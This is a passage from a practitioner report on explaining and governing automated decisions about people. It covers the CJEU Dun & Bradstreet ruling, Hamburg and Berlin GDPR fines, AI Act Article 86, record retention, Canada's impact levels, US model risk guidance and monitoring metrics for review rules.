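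A person subject to a solely automated decision with a significant effect can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal.

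The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must tell her which of her data the agency used and be clear enough for her to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

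An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose more, including its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. This would have made it easier to detect a false explanation. The CJEU did not require the list in every case, but it did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the actual result if this differed from the one it had sent her.

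A sole trader refused over a bank account might receive one of these letters:

| Letter | Would it help the trader contest the refusal? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our risk criteria" | No. It doesn't identify the data that counted |
| A page of model weights | No. Few people could find the error in it |
| "The account you gave is not in your name. We would have approved you if it had been, or if its holder had confirmed that it collects your payments" | Yes, provided that this was the actual reason |

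A company can be fined for failing to give such answers. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) that it had fined an unnamed financial company €492,000. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, and the company did not give them enough information when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which the HmbBfDI had reduced considerably because the company worked to improve its process.

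The published account contains criticism of the missing explanations but no finding that the automated refusals were themselves unlawful. A single complaint can lead to a fine. In a similar case, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, Berlin's regulator fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023 after one customer with a good credit history and a high income asked why the bank's software had refused a card.

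These duties are narrower where a person really took the decision, but the AI Act fills part of the gap. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) notes that this right can apply to decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and that the organisation must explain both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the duties for those systems have since been delayed, and organisations should check how the delay affects Article 86. Many fraud models will fall outside the article anyway because of the exception described earlier.

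### When an explanation would reveal too much

Austrian law had generally excluded access to data where access would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. If the organisation believes an answer contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

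The rules should deal separately with the risk that disclosure helps fraudsters. The GDPR lets EU countries restrict access rights to help prevent and detect crime, but only through legislation, so a company cannot create the restriction in its own policy. The UK has an exemption where disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. It covers only the information that would cause the harm, so the organisation must still disclose the rest.

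A practical test is whether a fraudster could use the explanation more easily than an honest applicant. "Your account must be in your name" is safe to disclose because an impostor can't easily arrange that. A fraudster who reads "We hold payments to accounts less than 30 days old" learns to wait. The organisation may be able to disclose that the account was new without giving the number of days. But if it refuses someone only because of the 30-day limit, it will struggle to explain the refusal without mentioning the limit, which is a good reason to use such a limit only to start a review.

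Detection methods can go in a separate part of the record that only a few people can open. That part must still contain the true reasons, because a regulator or court may ask for them. Rules against revealing a suspicion report may limit what a bank can show the applicant, but the bank's internal record should be complete.

Buyers should settle these questions with software vendors in the contract. According to an article on Mondaq about the ICO's plans, an organisation that uses a third party's tool to make decisions about people remains responsible for those decisions. If the vendor won't explain its score, the buyer may be unable to answer the applicant.

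### What to keep, and for how long

Before using an automated system, an organisation may need a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of what it plans to do with personal data, whether this is necessary, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects. Unlike Article 22, this covers systems in which a person makes the final decision, so adding a reviewer does not remove the duty. The escalation rule belongs in the assessment as a safeguard, along with evidence that reviewers can follow it. The organisation must revisit the assessment when the risk changes, for example when a model previously used only to rank cases is used to refuse them.

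In the UK, the ICO must also prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq reports that the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027 and advises organisations to review their impact assessments against the draft guidance in the meantime.

| Record | Duty | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | GDPR, for high-risk uses of personal data | No fixed period. The organisation needs a current version while the system runs |
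| Automatic logs of a high-risk AI system | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | At least six months for logs under the user's control, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Customer due diligence and transaction records | EU Anti-Money-Laundering Regulation, from 10 July 2027, for banks and other regulated firms | Five years after the relationship ends, the occasional transaction takes place or the firm refuses the customer. Authorities can extend this by up to five years |
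| Other personal data in supplier files | GDPR | As long as the organisation can justify. Tax and accounting laws set periods for some documents |

National anti-money-laundering laws already contain similar five-year rules. The EU regulation also requires firms to delete the personal data after five years unless another law requires them to keep it.

Keeping everything therefore carries legal risk too. In October 2024, after auditing companies in the credit-collection business, Hamburg's regulator imposed a €900,000 fine for breaches of deletion duties, according to the EDPB's *Hamburg SA conducts sector-wide investigation on credit collection services* (2024). This is almost twice its fine for the unexplained card refusals, although the two cases involved different companies and conduct.

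But if the organisation deletes a record too early, it can't defend the decision or learn from it. It can reduce this conflict by setting a separate retention period for each part of the record. An ordinary buyer rarely needs a director's passport image once someone has checked it, and can keep the result, date and method instead. The buyer may need the objection and the reasons until the time for legal claims has passed. For long-term statistics, it needs only the check, the outcome and the month. Removing the name may not make these statistics anonymous, because "a pump maker refused in March" could identify a one-person business.

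Deleting a record also has to include deleting its copies. Seeded test cases use old files, so the reviewers' training folder may still contain an applicant's file a year after the main system deleted it.

### Canada's impact levels and the American guidance on models

Canada's federal government classifies each system as a whole to decide when a person must be involved. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to assess the impact of any system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The assessment questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The table shows the directive as it stood before the June 2025 amendment.

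| Level | Likely impact of the decisions | May software decide alone? | Special approval for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Yes | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Yes | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | No | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | No | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

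The amendment strengthened senior officials' accountability and the requirements for testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the dividing line between levels II and III. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides, and use these records to correct the system.

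Canada's method is easier to apply than Article 22 because the department decides once per system whether a person must be involved, and publishes the result. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the method also covers decisions about businesses and systems that only assist an official. But the levels reflect a system's usual impact, which can differ greatly from its impact on one person. Software at level II could refuse a sole trader who depends on the decision for most of her income without human review, while a person must decide even the easiest approval at level III. A company that borrows the levels should add triggers for individual cases, such as when a person's income depends on the result.

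American bank regulators concentrate on whether a model works. On 17 April 2026, three agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work, so a bank policy that still relies on either is out of date. The guidance recommends comparing a model's output with what later happened, monitoring the model as conditions change, and having it challenged by experts with enough independence and influence to get it changed. It also warns that several models can fail together if they rely on the same data, much like the four checks that Tarn Pumps passed.

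The guidance can cover only part of a fraud process, because it excludes generative and agentic AI and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. If a bank scores payments with a statistical model, holds some under a fixed rule and has an AI agent summarise the alerts, the guidance applies only to the scoring model. The bank must still choose suitable controls for the rest. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets and creates no enforceable standards, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

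### Using the records to test the rules

The owner can use five measures to check whether a rule still works. The right value for each depends on the organisation's own cut-offs, customers and staff, so it cannot be copied from another organisation. A change in any measure has several possible causes.

| Measure | A rise could mean | A fall could mean | When to suspend automation |
|---|---|---|---|
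| Escalation rate: share of cases that go to a person | More fraud, a new kind of applicant, or a check that keeps failing | Better data, or a trigger that no longer fires | Stop automatic approvals if an essential check has not been running, or if nobody can explain a sharp fall |
| Minority findings later confirmed, as a share of those resolved | Fraudsters have learned to pass the other checks | A check has become less reliable, or reviewers dismiss its objections too easily | Stop approving automatically over this kind of objection once it is right often enough to justify a review |
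| Unverified identities approved by exception, as a share of approvals | The rule does not suit some honest applicants, or managers use exceptions to save time | Better ways to verify people, or staff who enter "verified" without proof | Stop automatic payments to this group if a sample finds fraud above the limit |
| Overdue cases, as a share of open cases | Too few reviewers, or evidence that takes longer to obtain | More staff, or hurried decisions | Stop automatic holds that cut off income if nobody can review them in time |
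| Successful appeals, as a share of appeals decided | Worse refusals, or clearer letters that help people send the right evidence | Better refusals, or people with good cases who have stopped appealing | Stop automatic refusals of the affected group if appeals reveal a repeated error, and at once if the rule itself is unlawful |

Small changes in the number of escalations from month to month may be due to chance. A bank that usually escalates 5% of 1,000 monthly applications should expect between about 36 and 64 escalations in most months. A buyer with 170 monthly applications and the same escalation rate should expect between about 3 and 14, so it may have to combine several months of data to see a trend.

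The choice of denominator can also hide a problem. Suppose reviewers examine 200 minority findings, confirm 6, refute 150 and cannot resolve 44. They have confirmed 3.8% of the findings they resolved, but if all 44 unresolved findings were correct, the true share would be 25% of the 200. The owner should report unresolved findings separately. Otherwise reviewers could change the rate by marking difficult cases as unresolved.

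Appeals need a second figure for a similar reason. Suppose 10 of 100 refused applicants appeal and 6 succeed. If the organisation then makes the appeal form harder to find, perhaps only 4 will appeal and 3 will succeed. The number of successful appeals would halve even though the decisions had not improved. The owner should therefore also track how many refused applicants appeal, and have someone re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

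The measures are more informative when read together. If overdue cases fall while the average review becomes much shorter and successful appeals rise, the reviewers are probably rushing. If escalations and confirmed findings rise together, the organisation may be facing a new type of fraud, and the diagnostic audits should show whether the system is approving some of it automatically.

Any suspension of automation should be as narrow as the problem allows. The bank in the earlier example can review only 720 of its 10,000 monthly applications, so sending every case to a person would create a backlog within days. It could instead stop automatic refusals for one group, or keep opening accounts but block payments from them until someone has checked them. The rule should name the person who may order a suspension the same day, and someone outside the team that runs the software should agree before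 it ends. Before agreeing, that person should know what caused the problem, test the correction on old cases and see the results of new audits.

Most reviews of a rule will lead to a small change. Suppose the bank-account rule sends 120 new suppliers to review in six months. In 90 cases the account belongs to a parent or sister company, in 24 the cause is a typing error or a trading name, 4 remain unsettled and 2 are frauds. Exempting accounts that belong to a parent company would be risky, because a fraudster could claim to have one. The reviews are also worth their €40 cost, since two frauds at €20,000 each amount to about €330 per review. It would be better for version 4 of the rule to require the account holder's name and relationship to the supplier on the application form, so that the reviewer can make the confirming call on the first day.
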